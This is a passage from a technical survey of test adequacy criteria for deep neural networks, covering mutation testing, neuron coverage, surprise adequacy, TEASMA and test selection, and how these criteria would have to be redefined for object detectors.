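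Statistical killing also breaks monotonicity, the rule that adding tests never lowers the score. Suppose the team adds 900 clear digits to the untidy suite, and each model is as accurate on them as it was on the clear suite. The difference in means shrinks to about 0.6 points and the p-value rises to 0.29, so the larger suite no longer kills the mutant. DeepMutation's class-based score cannot fall this way, because one image is enough to kill a class. A team using statistical killing should therefore test difficult conditions separately, so that thousands of easy images do not hide a loss of accuracy on a few hundred hard ones.

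### The training set as a yardstick

For operators with an adjustable strength, DeepCrime searches for the weakest damage that the test suite can detect, then does the same with the training set. The operator's score is the share of the strengths detected by the training set that the test suite also detects. Suppose the training set detects every mutant with at least 5% of its training data removed, while the test suite detects only those with at least 25% removed. The largest possible removal is 99%, so the score is (99 − 25) / (99 − 5), or 0.79. The suite's overall score is the average across operators.

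Humbatova and colleagues use the training set as the reference because a model should be most sensitive to the data it learned from. If the training set cannot kill a mutant, they treat the mutant as probably equivalent to the original and leave it out. This is a practical way to discard mutants that no suite could kill, but like the filter in input distribution coverage, it depends on what the training set contains. If all the training images show daylight, DeepCrime may drop a mutant that performs worse than the original only at night, even if night images in the test suite could kill it. A score of 1 means that the suite detects the same damage as the training set, which is less reassuring when the training set has gaps.

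### Telling weak suites from strong ones

Jahangirova and Tonella compared mutation score with two older criteria, neuron coverage and surprise adequacy. For each of four classifiers, they used the full test set, random samples of 50% and 5% of it, and two suites of equal size, one easy and one difficult. The difficult suite contained images that the model misclassified or was less confident about. They singled out surprise adequacy as correlating well with mutation score.

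That is modest support for surprise adequacy, because five suites per model are very few for a correlation and three of them differ mainly in size. The easy and difficult suites make a fairer comparison, but images that leave a model unsure also tend to have unusual activations, so the two scores could agree even if neither tracks real faults.

Humbatova and colleagues tested whether mutation score falls when the test suite is weaker. For classifiers, they weakened the suite by removing every test image on which the model was less than fully confident, then measured the relative fall in the score. DeepCrime's score fell significantly more than DeepMutation++'s. DeepMutation++ is a later version of DeepMutation that alters models only after training. The assumption that one suite is weaker than the other is safer here than in the neural coverage experiments, because the weak suite is a subset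 of the strong one.

### Generating tests that kill more mutants

*DEEPMETIS* (Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that generates new test inputs to expose the mutants a suite has missed. For handwritten digits, the tool converts an image into smooth curves, shifts one of the points that control their shape, and converts the result back into pixels. It repeats this over many generations, favouring images that bring five trained copies of the mutant closer to a mistake and that differ from the images already found. It keeps an image only if the original model still classifies it correctly and at least one copy of the mutant does not.

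The standard MNIST test set already had a mutation score of 100%, and the test set for a second model, which predicts gaze direction, scored 92.5%, so Riccio and colleagues had to weaken both sets to leave much room for improvement. The weakened MNIST suite still had 4,813 images, but they were all easy ones that the model classified with full confidence, and the suite failed to expose a mutant trained on only about a tenth of the data.

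DeepMetis increased the weakened suites' ability to kill mutants by an average of 63%. To simulate an unknown fault, Riccio and colleagues set one mutant aside and generated tests only from mutants made by other operators. The enlarged suites killed the excluded mutant 82% of the time. This is good evidence that the new tests are useful beyond the mutants they target. But the simulated faults were also DeepCrime mutants, because Riccio and colleagues knew of no public collection of reproducible real faults.

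### How closely mutants resemble real faults

Mutation testing is useful only if tests that kill mutants also expose real faults. Studies of Java projects and of production code at Google support this link for ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) made what they describe as the first such comparison of pre-training and post-training mutants of neural networks. They took 86 real faults, each with a faulty and a corrected version, from four public collections and used DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ to make mutants of the corrected versions.

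They trained each model five times and calculated a killing probability for every test input. This is the share of the five trainings in which the original gets the input right and the altered model gets it wrong. With *m* as an input's killing probability for the mutant and *f* as its killing probability for the real fault, they computed two measures:

coupling = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

similarity = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

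Coupling is high if the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the fault. Similarity also requires that the inputs that expose the fault kill the mutant. Suppose three inputs kill the mutant with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0, and expose the fault with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Coupling is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83, but similarity is 1.0/2.4, or 0.42, because the third input often exposes the fault but never kills the mutant.

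| | Pre-training mutants | Post-training mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Median coupling, by operator | mostly above 0.50, at best about 0.60 | at best about 0.50 |
| Median similarity, by operator | about 0.15 to 0.25 | below 0.20 |
| Faults for which this approach had the highest median coupling | 56 of 86 | 30 of 86 |
| Faults for which this approach had the highest median similarity | 64 of 86 | 22 of 86 |

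Ahmed and colleagues counted ties in favour of pre-training mutants, which somewhat inflates those mutants' advantage in the last two rows, but the advantage is still statistically significant on both measures. Even pre-training mutants are not very realistic, though. A similarity of 0.25 means that most inputs that expose the mutant or the fault do not expose both to the same degree. A suite that kills many mutants can detect some kinds of damage, but its score is weak evidence that it would detect a particular real fault.

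Mutants resembled faults in the training program more closely than faults in the training data, such as missing values and duplicates. Their similarity to the data faults stayed below 0.4. Changing weights after training was especially unlikely to reproduce the effects of bad data.

The real faults are a questionable reference. Ahmed and colleagues could use only 86 of the 221 faults in the four collections. They also cite a study by Jahangirova and others that reproduced only 52% of the faults in curated datasets, and another that reproduced about 3% of relevant GitHub issues and Stack Overflow posts. The 86 usable faults may not be typical. One of them came from a program with only 20 training examples. Three others came from programs that used the same artificial dataset, which was so easy that nearly all the mutants reached perfect accuracy. Mutants that resemble the faults in programs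 like these may not resemble those in a large image model.

### The cost in trained models

By default, DeepCrime trains the original model and each mutant 20 times, so an analysis with 100 mutants requires 2,020 trainings. This is feasible for a digit classifier that trains in minutes, but if one training takes a day, the analysis takes more than five years on a single machine. Jahangirova and Tonella trained 16,300 pre-training mutants to study five models. Even for LeNet-5 on MNIST, generating and analysing DeepCrime mutants took more than 123 hours in the *TEASMA* study.

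Post-training mutation is about 60 to 150 times faster, according to studies cited by Ahmed and colleagues. However, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, found that existing post-training methods often produce unstable mutants, whose behaviour changes when the tester retrains the original model or applies the same operator again. Their tool checks for stability automatically and generates mutants about 61 times faster than DeepCrime, but it is slightly less sensitive to test suite quality. Nobody has yet compared its mutants with real faults in this way.

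Another way to save time is to make fewer mutants. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026) rate each mutant on how hard it is to kill and how closely it resembles a real fault. They used 62 faults to find the operator settings for which at least a quarter of the mutants scored above the median on both. Applying only those settings to 24 other faults cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, and hardly changed the median ratings.

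The selected mutants were only slightly better than the full set. The share above the median on both ratings rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, but about 25% would be above both by chance if the ratings were unrelated. A random selection of the same size should also leave the medians roughly unchanged. Much of the saving comes from making fewer mutants. At five trainings per mutant, the reduced set still requires nearly 11,000 trainings, or about 460 for each of the 24 faults.

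## Whether higher scores mean more faults found: the evidence from classifiers

A high coverage or mutation score is useful only if test suites with high scores find more of a model's faults. Checking this requires a separate measure of how many faults each suite finds. Researchers have used four such measures for classifiers, and a criterion can do well on one and badly on another.

| Yardstick | What researchers measure | Main weakness |
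|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | How many altered inputs fool the model | Such alterations are rare in ordinary use |
| Natural mispredictions | Wrong answers on ordinary inputs | Many can share one cause |
| Clustered faults | Groups of similar wrong answers | The groups depend on the clustering method |
| Robustness after retraining | How well the model resists attacks after training on the new tests | The result also depends on how the team retrains |

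Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied several measures to the same test suites in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. One of their models classifies IMDb film reviews as positive or negative, and another recognises MNIST digits. They picked between 50 and 200 inputs (125 on average), either at random or by highest distance-based surprise (DSA), and counted the wrong predictions and the clusters those predictions formed.

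| Inputs picked | Reviews: wrong predictions | Reviews: clusters | Digits: wrong predictions | Digits: clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| By highest surprise | 123.0 | 2.0 | 59.8 | 11.8 |

For digits, selecting inputs by surprise is better than random selection on both measures. For reviews, it finds almost six times as many wrong predictions as random selection but only half as many clusters, so a random sample would be better for a team that wants different kinds of failure.

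Clusters are the better measure if each one has its own cause. Zhang and colleagues checked this by retraining models on 85% of the inputs in one cluster. For MNIST, accuracy rose by an average of 67 percentage points on the rest of that cluster and 21 points on the other clusters; for IMDb, the gains were 79 and 16 points. These gaps are wider than the one in the earlier study, but the check covered only three clusters per dataset.

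Some of the study's cluster counts can't be right, however. For one model that detects Android malware, random selection found an average of 0.25 wrong predictions but 4.25 clusters, although every cluster must contain at least one wrong prediction. Two of the IMDb settings also have identical cluster counts for all 15 selection methods. The counts of wrong predictions are probably more reliable.

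### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Researchers began to doubt neuron coverage soon after it was introduced. Zenan Li and colleagues studied natural inputs in 2019, and Dong and colleagues examined 100 models. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) describe such early work as preliminary evidence that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness and that structural criteria, which count parts of the network, could be misleading.

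They then ran a much larger experiment, in which they modified two standard attack methods, CW and PGD, to raise neuron coverage while trying to fool the model. The modified CW attack looks for a small change δ to an image x that minimises

c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ D(outₗ(x + δ), U)

The first term is low when the changed image fools the model, and the second keeps the change small. The third measures how far the neurons' outputs are from being equal, summed over the layers *l* (U is a uniform distribution). A larger λ spreads activity more evenly within each layer, which tends to push more neurons above the coverage threshold.

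Harel-Canada and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 100,000, along with the attack settings and the layer whose activity they tried to spread. They used six classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and two steering models trained on Udacity, a dataset of images from a car's front camera. This produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each. For every suite, they measured three things:

- The attack success rate, which is the share of altered images that the model gets wrong.
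- How natural the images look, according to two scores that researchers use to judge computer-generated images.
- How evenly the model's predictions are spread over the classes.

They then calculated the correlation between each result and neuron coverage for every combination of model, attack and coverage threshold. They counted correlations of 0.7 or higher as strong.

| Result | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations | Total |
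|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 | 33 | 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 | 64 |
| Even spread of predictions | 3 | 21 | 64 |

In experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, neuron coverage did not reliably predict attack success. More than half of the correlations between the two were weak (below 0.3 in either direction), and at most thresholds their average was close to zero. The correlations also changed sign with the settings. For one ten-layer digit classifier under the CW attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2. The paper concludes that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more lopsided predictions. The claim about defects is too strong, because the correlations with attack success were not consistently negative.

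The design also makes a negative result more likely. As λ increases, the attack gives more weight to spreading activity and less to fooling the model, and a search is likely to do worse on one objective when it must also meet another. The average success rate fell from 65% with λ at 0 to 35% with λ at 100,000. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as the goal of a test generator. It is weaker evidence about whether a suite of ordinary images with higher coverage finds more faults than one with lower coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they do not call neuron coverage useless.

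### Retraining on tests that raise coverage

Yan and colleagues (2020) asked whether tests chosen for coverage help improve a model. They compared DeepHunter, which uses coverage to guide its search through image changes such as rotation and blurring, with PGD, which uses the model's gradients to find small pixel changes that increase its error. PGD uncovered more failures, and retraining on DeepHunter's images did not steadily improve the models as coverage rose.

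In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the study with a larger model, ResNet-56, and with EuroSAT, a dataset of higher-resolution satellite images. In total they tested nine models on four datasets. They also added a second gradient method that needs less computation, and alternated between generating tests and retraining, as a development team would.

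The replication confirmed both findings. However, comparing DeepHunter with PGD is an imperfect test of coverage because PGD uses direct information about what increases the model's error. PGD should therefore find more failures even if coverage is a sensible measure of a finished test suite.

In another experiment, which isolated the effect of coverage better, Yang and colleagues divided the generated images into those that raised coverage and those that left it unchanged, then retrained models on each group. They found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained models, using measures such as the share of adversarial images that still fooled the models. If coverage identified the most valuable tests, the first group should have had a visible advantage, although the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the groups are equally useful.

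One result is more favourable to coverage-guided tools. Retraining on the gradient methods' images did not fix the failures DeepHunter had found, nor did retraining on DeepHunter's images fix those the gradient methods had found. Yan and colleagues had suggested that this was because gradient methods cannot rotate or blur an image. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by restricting DeepHunter to pixel changes of the kind gradient methods can make, and retraining with gradient methods still did not fix its failures. The two approaches therefore seem to expose different weaknesses, which a count of failures would not show. It is unclear whether DeepHunter finds different failures because of its coverage guidance or because of some other part of its search.

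### How suite size and class balance distort the results

Larger test suites usually reach more coverage targets and trigger more faults. If a study mixes suites of different sizes, coverage and fault counts will rise together even if suite size is the only link between them.

Suppose 2% of images reach any given coverage target, 1% trigger any given fault, and the two are unrelated. A random suite of *n* images reaches a given target with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ and triggers a given fault with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

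| Images in the suite | Expected coverage | Expected fault detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | 87% | 63% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99% |

Coverage predicts fault detection almost perfectly across these three suite sizes, but not at all among suites of exactly 100 images. A tester choosing between two suites needs evidence from suites of equal size, because larger suites are already known to find more faults.

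Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared test suites of equal size and found that even geometric diversity was only weakly linked to faults. Many other studies do not control for size. The survey by Guo and colleagues lists nine studies that added error-revealing inputs to a suite and measured the change in coverage, but only five that varied the number of such inputs while keeping suite size fixed. It lists only one that measured the correlation between coverage and suite size.

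The mix of classes can mislead in the same way. A suite with all ten digits will usually activate more neurons than a suite of the same size with only two, because different digits activate different neurons. It will probably also trigger more kinds of fault, since a misread 4 and a misread 7 tend to fall into different clusters. Coverage and fault detection then rise together because both depend on the number of classes. Researchers can prevent this by drawing the same number of images from each class.

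Harel-Canada and colleagues controlled for suite size and class balance by starting every suite from 100 images, with the same number from each class. But they found that some classes already had higher neuron coverage than others, and that raising coverage pushed the model's predictions for the altered images towards those classes. A generator that starts with a balanced set can therefore still produce a suite for which the model predicts mainly a few classes.

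### Evidence in favour of coverage

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage: How Far Are We?* (2020) reaches a more positive conclusion than most of these studies. It reports positive results for surprise coverage, a non-structural criterion, and finds that structural and non-structural criteria complement each other. If two criteria respond to different weaknesses, a team may benefit from using both, even if neither is a good guide by itself.

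Later work also tends to favour surprise over counting neurons. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which surprise-based scores were better at detecting errors on inputs resembling the training data. Like the earlier accuracy results for surprise, this is stronger evidence for ranking single inputs by surprise than for judging whole test suites by surprise coverage.

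Guo and colleagues conclude that current coverage criteria often correlate only weakly with error detection, and that measures of surprise and model uncertainty work better for choosing tests. They suggest combining coverage with other information, such as the mix of classes and how likely an input is to cause an error.

### TEASMA: fitting a curve for each model

*TEASMA* is based on the idea that a score such as 80% may indicate different fault detection rates in different models. A test suite's fault detection rate is the share of known faults that it triggers at least once. The method measures how the score relates to this rate for one particular model, then uses that relationship to assess new test suites.

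1. The tester runs the training set through the model and clusters the images that the model gets wrong. Each cluster counts as one fault.
2. The tester draws 300 random subsets of the training set at each of several sizes, and keeps adding sizes until the fault detection rates range from below 5% to above 95%.
3. For every subset, the tester calculates the adequacy score and the fault detection rate.
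4. The tester fits a curve that predicts the rate from the score. The options are a straight line, a quadratic curve, an exponential curve and a regression tree, which divides the scores into ranges and predicts an average for each. The one that fits best becomes the prediction model.
5. The tester calculates the score of a new test suite and reads the predicted fault detection rate from the curve, along with a 95% prediction interval.

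The new suite needs no labels. If the curve predicts that the suite would trigger only 40% of the known faults, the team can collect more images before paying for labels. The team still has to decide what percentage is high enough.

The TEASMA study tested the method on eight combinations of model and dataset, from a small digit classifier to a large ImageNet model, with between 191 and 3,118 faults each. It used four criteria: the class-based mutation score from DeepMutation, distance-based surprise coverage (DSC), likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC), and input distribution coverage (IDC). All the mutants were generated after training.

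The table shows how well the predictions matched the measured rates on subsets of the test data. R² is the share of the variation in the measured rates that a straight line through the predictions explains. A slope above 1 means the method predicted too few faults. The last column is the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

| Criterion | R² | Slope | Average error |
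|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.95 to 1.23 | 0.09 |
| DSC | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.81 to 1.67 | 0.17 |
| IDC | 0.90 to 0.99 | 1.10 to 1.62 | 0.18 |
| LSC | 0.79 to 0.99 | 1.48 to 8.32 | not reported |

Mutation score gave the best predictions. With an error of 0.09, a suite predicted to trigger 70% of the faults might typically trigger about 61% or 79%. With LSC, the true rate was about eight times the prediction for two of the models. The high R² values don't rule out such errors, because a prediction can rise and fall with the true rate and still be far too low.

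The curves differed greatly between models. A mutation score of 0.8 corresponded to a fault detection rate of 0.2 for a VGG-16 trained on house numbers, but to 0.8 for a LeNet-4 trained on clothing images. For DSC, subsets that triggered nearly all the faults had coverage below 0.4 on two models and close to 1 on another. A raw score therefore means different things for different models, and a standard requiring the same score from every model would be far stricter for some than for others.

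This is TEASMA's most useful finding, and it answers part of the criticism of artificial mutants. Ahmed and colleagues found that mutants made by altering trained models only weakly resemble real faults. TEASMA argues that the weak resemblance matters less if the curve can translate one measurement into the other.

The study also reports rank correlations of 0.98 or higher between all four scores and the fault detection rate on the training subsets. These correlations are much weaker evidence than they look, because the subsets varied in size, and size alone could account for much of them. Results for another version of the mutation score support this explanation. This version averages, over all the images in a suite, the share of mutants whose predictions differ from the original model's, so it does not rise just because the suite is larger. Its correlation with the fault detection rate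 was below 0.1 for every model. The study omits an obvious comparison with a curve that predicts the fault detection rate from the number of images alone.

Size probably does not fully explain the results. The models generally made more mistakes on test images than on training images, so a test subset triggers more faults than a training subset of the same size. A curve based only on size would predict too few faults on the test data, as IDC did for all eight models. Mutation score came closer, perhaps because images that are hard for the original model are also more likely to distinguish it from its mutants. This suggests mutation score adds some information about the model's weaknesses beyond size, but the study does not measure how much.

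TEASMA can also miss new kinds of fault. The study assigned each misclassified test image to the nearest cluster of training mistakes, so an error with a new cause would count as a known fault. The method assumes that training and test images come from similar conditions, so gaps in the training set limit it, as they do input distribution coverage and DeepCrime.

Computing time is another limitation. TEASMA took about five times as long with mutation score as with DSC, and about eight times as long as with IDC. The experiments would have taken around five months in total on one GPU. A team must fit a new curve whenever it updates the model, but can reuse that curve for any number of test suites.

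### Choosing tests for three different purposes

Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods of choosing test inputs for three purposes: finding failures, estimating a model's accuracy from a small labelled sample, and selecting inputs for retraining. Several of the methods use adequacy scores to pick inputs, so the results for surprise, for example, apply to the most surprising inputs, not to surprise coverage.

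The experiments cover 13 models of images, text and Android apps. Besides the original test sets, Zhang and colleagues built mixed sets in which half the inputs came from changed conditions. They used five kinds of change, or distribution shift:

- Corrupted inputs had changes such as blur or noise.
- Adversarial inputs had alterations meant to fool the model.
- Natural shifts came from using a similar dataset from another source.
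- Temporal shifts came from using Android apps from later years.
- Label shifts changed the mix of classes, for example by making most of the digits 0 to 3.

The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings. The suites contain 125 inputs on average. DeepGini picks the inputs on which the model is least certain.

| Selection method | Wrong predictions found | Error in estimated accuracy, percentage points |
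|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.2 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 35.9 |
| Distance-based surprise | 105.1 | 73.1 |

Distance-based surprise found by far the most failures but gave the worst estimate of accuracy. One of the digit classifiers was 98.7% accurate on the full test set, but the estimate from the images picked by surprise would be about 48%. Failures are useful for debugging, but a suite full of them does not represent ordinary use. A team that wants both a list of failures and a fair estimate of accuracy needs a separate sample for each.

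Picking inputs to maximise neuron coverage found fewer failures overall than random picking. Most of the gap comes from the film reviews, where it found an average of 1.4 wrong predictions, compared with 25.7 for random picking. On Udacity, however, neuron coverage found the most failures, with an average of 66 steering errors compared with 38 for random picking, and was best or tied for best in six of the eight settings. This counts in its favour, although distance-based surprise and DeepGini could not be tested there because they need classes.

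The choice of method made little difference to retraining. Random selection improved accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points over all 30 settings, and the best method improved it by 4.5. Most of the gains came from adversarial data. Retraining on ordinary or slightly changed data often had little effect or made the model worse. Distance-based surprise again did badly, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. The inputs that expose the most failures are not necessarily the best ones for retraining.

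The rankings for finding failures and estimating accuracy stayed largely the same across the five kinds of shift and across suite sizes from 50 to 200. The rankings for retraining changed with suite size. A diversity measure based on the standard deviation of image features moved from last place to first as the suite grew, so it is difficult to recommend a retraining method from an experiment with a single suite size.

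### The datasets behind the evidence

| Study | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Harel-Canada and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Udacity |
| Yang and colleagues | EuroSAT and three others |
| *TEASMA* | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, ImageNet |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST, Udacity, IMDb, AndroZoo, and altered or related data |

The wider field relies on much the same data and similar models. Of the 89 papers in the survey by Guo and colleagues, 64 use MNIST, 48 use CIFAR-10, 25 use ImageNet, 16 use SVHN, 11 use Fashion-MNIST and 9 use Udacity. LeNet appears in 50 papers, VGG in 44 and ResNet in 41.

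MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN contain only images no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. ImageNet and Udacity have larger images, but the model still gives one answer for the whole picture, either a class or a steering angle. None of the experiments in the table tests whether a higher score helps find missed objects, misplaced boxes or false detections. Only a few studies, including one on person detection, have examined adequacy criteria on detectors.

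## What has to be redefined before a criterion can be computed on a detector

A tester must decide what counts as one test, one neuron and one failure before computing any of these criteria on an object detector. Each decision can change the score of the same test suite on the same model.

### The image, the object or the candidate box

Each image is one test for a classifier, but someone testing a detector can count images, objects, or the candidate boxes that the network proposes before it removes duplicates. A suite of 1,000 COCO images contains about 7,300 objects. If the detector proposes 1,000 candidates per image, it produces a million candidates for the suite, mostly on background.

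Counting failures by image loses detail about individual objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of two detectors looking at a picture of a person, a bike and a dog. Both find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. Both detectors fail when the unit is the image, but when the unit is the object, at least one detector is right about 2/3 of the objects and both are right about 1/3.

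Nagao and Machida call the 2/3 figure "coverage", but they mean something different from test coverage. Their measure, Cov_OD, describes several detectors that run together, and an error is covered if another detector avoids it:

Cov_OD = 1 − average over images of (errors that all detectors share / all objects and false boxes)

A high value means that the detectors compensate for one another's errors, but it doesn't show that the test images were adequate. The formula also gives a perfect score to any image with no objects and no boxes, so adding pictures of empty road can raise Cov_OD.

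A tester who counts objects must choose between labelled and predicted ones. Labelled objects require annotation, which removes one advantage of activation-based criteria. Predicted objects need no annotation, but they exclude every object the detector missed.

Research on active learning, which selects images to label for training, has the same problem. In *Localization-Aware Active Learning for Object Detection* (2018), a box's uncertainty is 1 minus its highest class probability, and an image's uncertainty is that of its most uncertain box, so a pedestrian without a predicted box adds nothing. *Towards Rapid Prototyping and Comparability in Active Learning for Deep Object Detection* (2022) lists the sum and the average as alternatives to the maximum. Suppose one image has boxes with uncertainties of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has ten boxes at 0.2. The first image scores higher under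 the maximum and the average, but the second scores higher under the sum, by 2.0 to 0.8.

In *Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), choosing data to label by uncertainty picked the most boxes and the fewest frames, mainly from busy streets, while choosing by location picked the most frames and the fewest boxes. This complicates the advice to compare test suites of equal size, because one suite of 500 images could contain 600 objects and another 6,000.

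Objects in the same picture also share its weather, lighting and camera, so fifty pedestrians in one foggy photograph are only one example of fog. Maier-Hein and colleagues warn against ignoring this kind of grouping when averaging results, for example when some patients contribute more images than others.

### A neuron in a convolutional layer

In a convolutional layer, a tester can count every position in a filter's output grid (a channel, or feature map) as a neuron, or reduce the grid to one number, such as its average or maximum. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing steering models, averages each channel and compares the result with a threshold of 0.2.

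These definitions give very different totals. Ma and colleagues count 268 neurons in LeNet-5, but in a common version of that network the first layer's six channels alone contain 3,456 positions. Huang, Bu and colleagues list 44,426 neurons for a LeNet-5 in *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023). A common version has exactly that many weights and biases, so they seem to have counted parameters instead of neurons.

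In a detector, a layer with 256 channels on an 80 × 60 grid has 256 neurons if each channel counts as one, or about 1.2 million if each position in each channel does. Neural coverage (NLC) and the Mahalanobis version of surprise adequacy both use a covariance matrix, which has 65,536 entries under the first count and about 1.5 trillion under the second. In practice, these scores need some form of pooling, which combines the positions of a channel into one number.

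Pooling can hide a missed pedestrian. Suppose a channel responds to people, and each pedestrian covers 20 of the channel's 4,800 positions. The channel's value is 1.0 where the detector finds a person, 0.1 where it misses one, and zero everywhere else.

| Image | Mean of the channel | Maximum of the channel |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, found | 0.0042 | 1.0 |
| Two pedestrians, one missed | 0.0046 | 1.0 |
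| Two pedestrians, both found | 0.0083 | 1.0 |

The maximum is the same in all three cases because one strong response is enough. The mean changes, but all three values are far below a threshold of 0.2. A single person standing closer to the camera and covering 40 positions would also give a mean of 0.0083. These results follow from the arithmetic and hold for any detector. Averaging is easier to defend for a steering model, which produces one output for the whole scene.

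Counting every position would distinguish the two pedestrians, but coverage would also rise whenever the same person appeared somewhere else in the picture, so a tester could increase it just by shifting images sideways.

A better option is probably to pool only the positions inside each object's box, which gives every object its own activation trace. *Active Learning for Object Detection with Non-Redundant Informative Sampling* (2023) proposes something similar for choosing training images, using object features from the detector's intermediate layers. In the example, pooling inside each box would give the missed pedestrian a value of 0.1 and the other pedestrian 1.0, but the tester needs a label to know where the missed pedestrian is.

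### What counts as a failure

A detector can miss an object, report a box where there is no object, place a box badly, or give an object the wrong class. True negatives, the places where it correctly reports nothing, are harder to count, because an image of 640 × 480 pixels contains about 24 billion possible rectangles and nearly all of them are true negatives. Nagao and Machida therefore leave them out and define accuracy as the number of correct boxes divided by the sum of correct boxes, false boxes and missed objects.

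Suppose an image shows four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes. Three of the boxes each overlap a different pedestrian, with IoUs of 0.82, 0.55 and 0.48. The fourth box is on a lamp post.

| Minimum IoU | Correct boxes | False boxes | Missed pedestrians | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.14 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the box with an IoU of 0.48 counts as two errors, a false box and a missed pedestrian. An engineer would probably call it one misplaced box, which would reduce the error count from four to three. The misplacement may hardly matter for a car that only needs to brake, but it could matter a lot for a robot that has to grasp something.

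Whether the image as a whole failed depends on the rule. If any error is a failure, the image failed at all three thresholds. Most crowded images would also fail under this rule. A detector that finds each object with 90% probability, independently of the others, finds all seven objects in an image only 48% of the time. If finding half the pedestrians is enough, the image passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.75. For a driving system, I'd count the image as a failure because one pedestrian has no box at all.

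In *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022) alter an image and divide the altered image's mAP by the original's. They count a bug if the ratio is at or below a limit the tester sets.

This definition depends on the confidence values as well as the boxes. Suppose the detector is perfect on a clear image and returns the four boxes above when the image is foggy. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, average precision is 0.5 if the two correct boxes have the highest confidence and, under the usual calculation, 0.25 if they have the lowest. With a limit of 0.3, the four boxes count as a bug only in the second case.

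Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tried a stricter definition, in which the altered image must have higher neuron coverage than the original. They calculate coverage for each image separately, although the original criterion combines all the images in a suite. An altered image can therefore pass this check even if it activates only neurons that other images in the suite already activate.

Counting faults requires another change, because Aghababaeyan and colleagues' clusters depend on the true and predicted classes. Some detection errors lack one of these, such as a missed pedestrian, which has no predicted class, or a box on a lamp post, which has no true class. The clustering would need an extra "nothing" class. It would also need features from the relevant part of the image, because whole-image features would make two unrelated errors in the same picture look more alike than they are.

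### Which class surprise should use

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) needs one predicted class per input, but a street image may contain people, cars and traffic lights. The natural solution is to calculate surprise for each box using that box's predicted class. If the detector mistook a lamp post for a pedestrian, that box would be compared with real pedestrians from the training set and might have a high surprise value, which would help flag the error. A pedestrian the detector missed would have no box, and therefore no surprise value.

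DSA also needs the distance to another class, and a person detector has only one class. A tester could use background regions as the second class, but there are billions to choose from, and storing more of them can only bring the nearest one closer. The score would therefore depend on how many regions the tester stored. The Mahalanobis version does not need a second class.

The closest adaptation with published measurements is for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020), an industrial study for autonomous driving, found that more surprising images tended to have lower IoU for a given class or group of classes in the image.

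This is encouraging, but segmentation avoids the main difficulty with detection, which is that a detector may return nothing where it misses an object. A segmentation model that misses a pedestrian still labels the pedestrian's pixels as something else, so there is an output to examine. The study also points out that leaving an image unlabelled means accepting the model's output as correct. For a detector, that includes accepting that it missed no objects.

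### Boundaries for existence and position

A detector chooses between classes and also decides whether to report an object at all, usually by comparing a confidence value with a cut-off. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 pairs, and each class also has a boundary between reporting an object of that class and reporting nothing.

These existence boundaries could help find missed objects without labels. If the cut-off is 0.5 and a candidate box on the fourth pedestrian has a confidence of 0.45, the final output omits the box, but a criterion computed on the candidates can record it as a near miss. A pedestrian with no candidate near the cut-off would still go unnoticed.

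Position is different because a box can move smoothly without crossing any boundary in the model. A boundary exists only once the tester sets a minimum IoU. If the minimum is 0.5, a box with an IoU of 0.48 counts as incorrect, but lowering the minimum to 0.45 would make it correct without any change to the detector. Measuring how close a predicted box is to this boundary also requires a labelled box.

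### Encoding small objects

Cropping and enlarging each object would keep an autoencoder from dropping small, distant pedestrians, but it would also remove the object's size and position, which may be what made the pedestrian hard to detect. The tester could add size and position back as separate features.

A suite also exceeds geometric diversity's default limit of 512 items much sooner when its items are objects instead of images. COCO averages 7.3 objects per image, so 71 images are enough to exceed the limit. The tester would then have to use more features or calculate diversity for small groups of objects.

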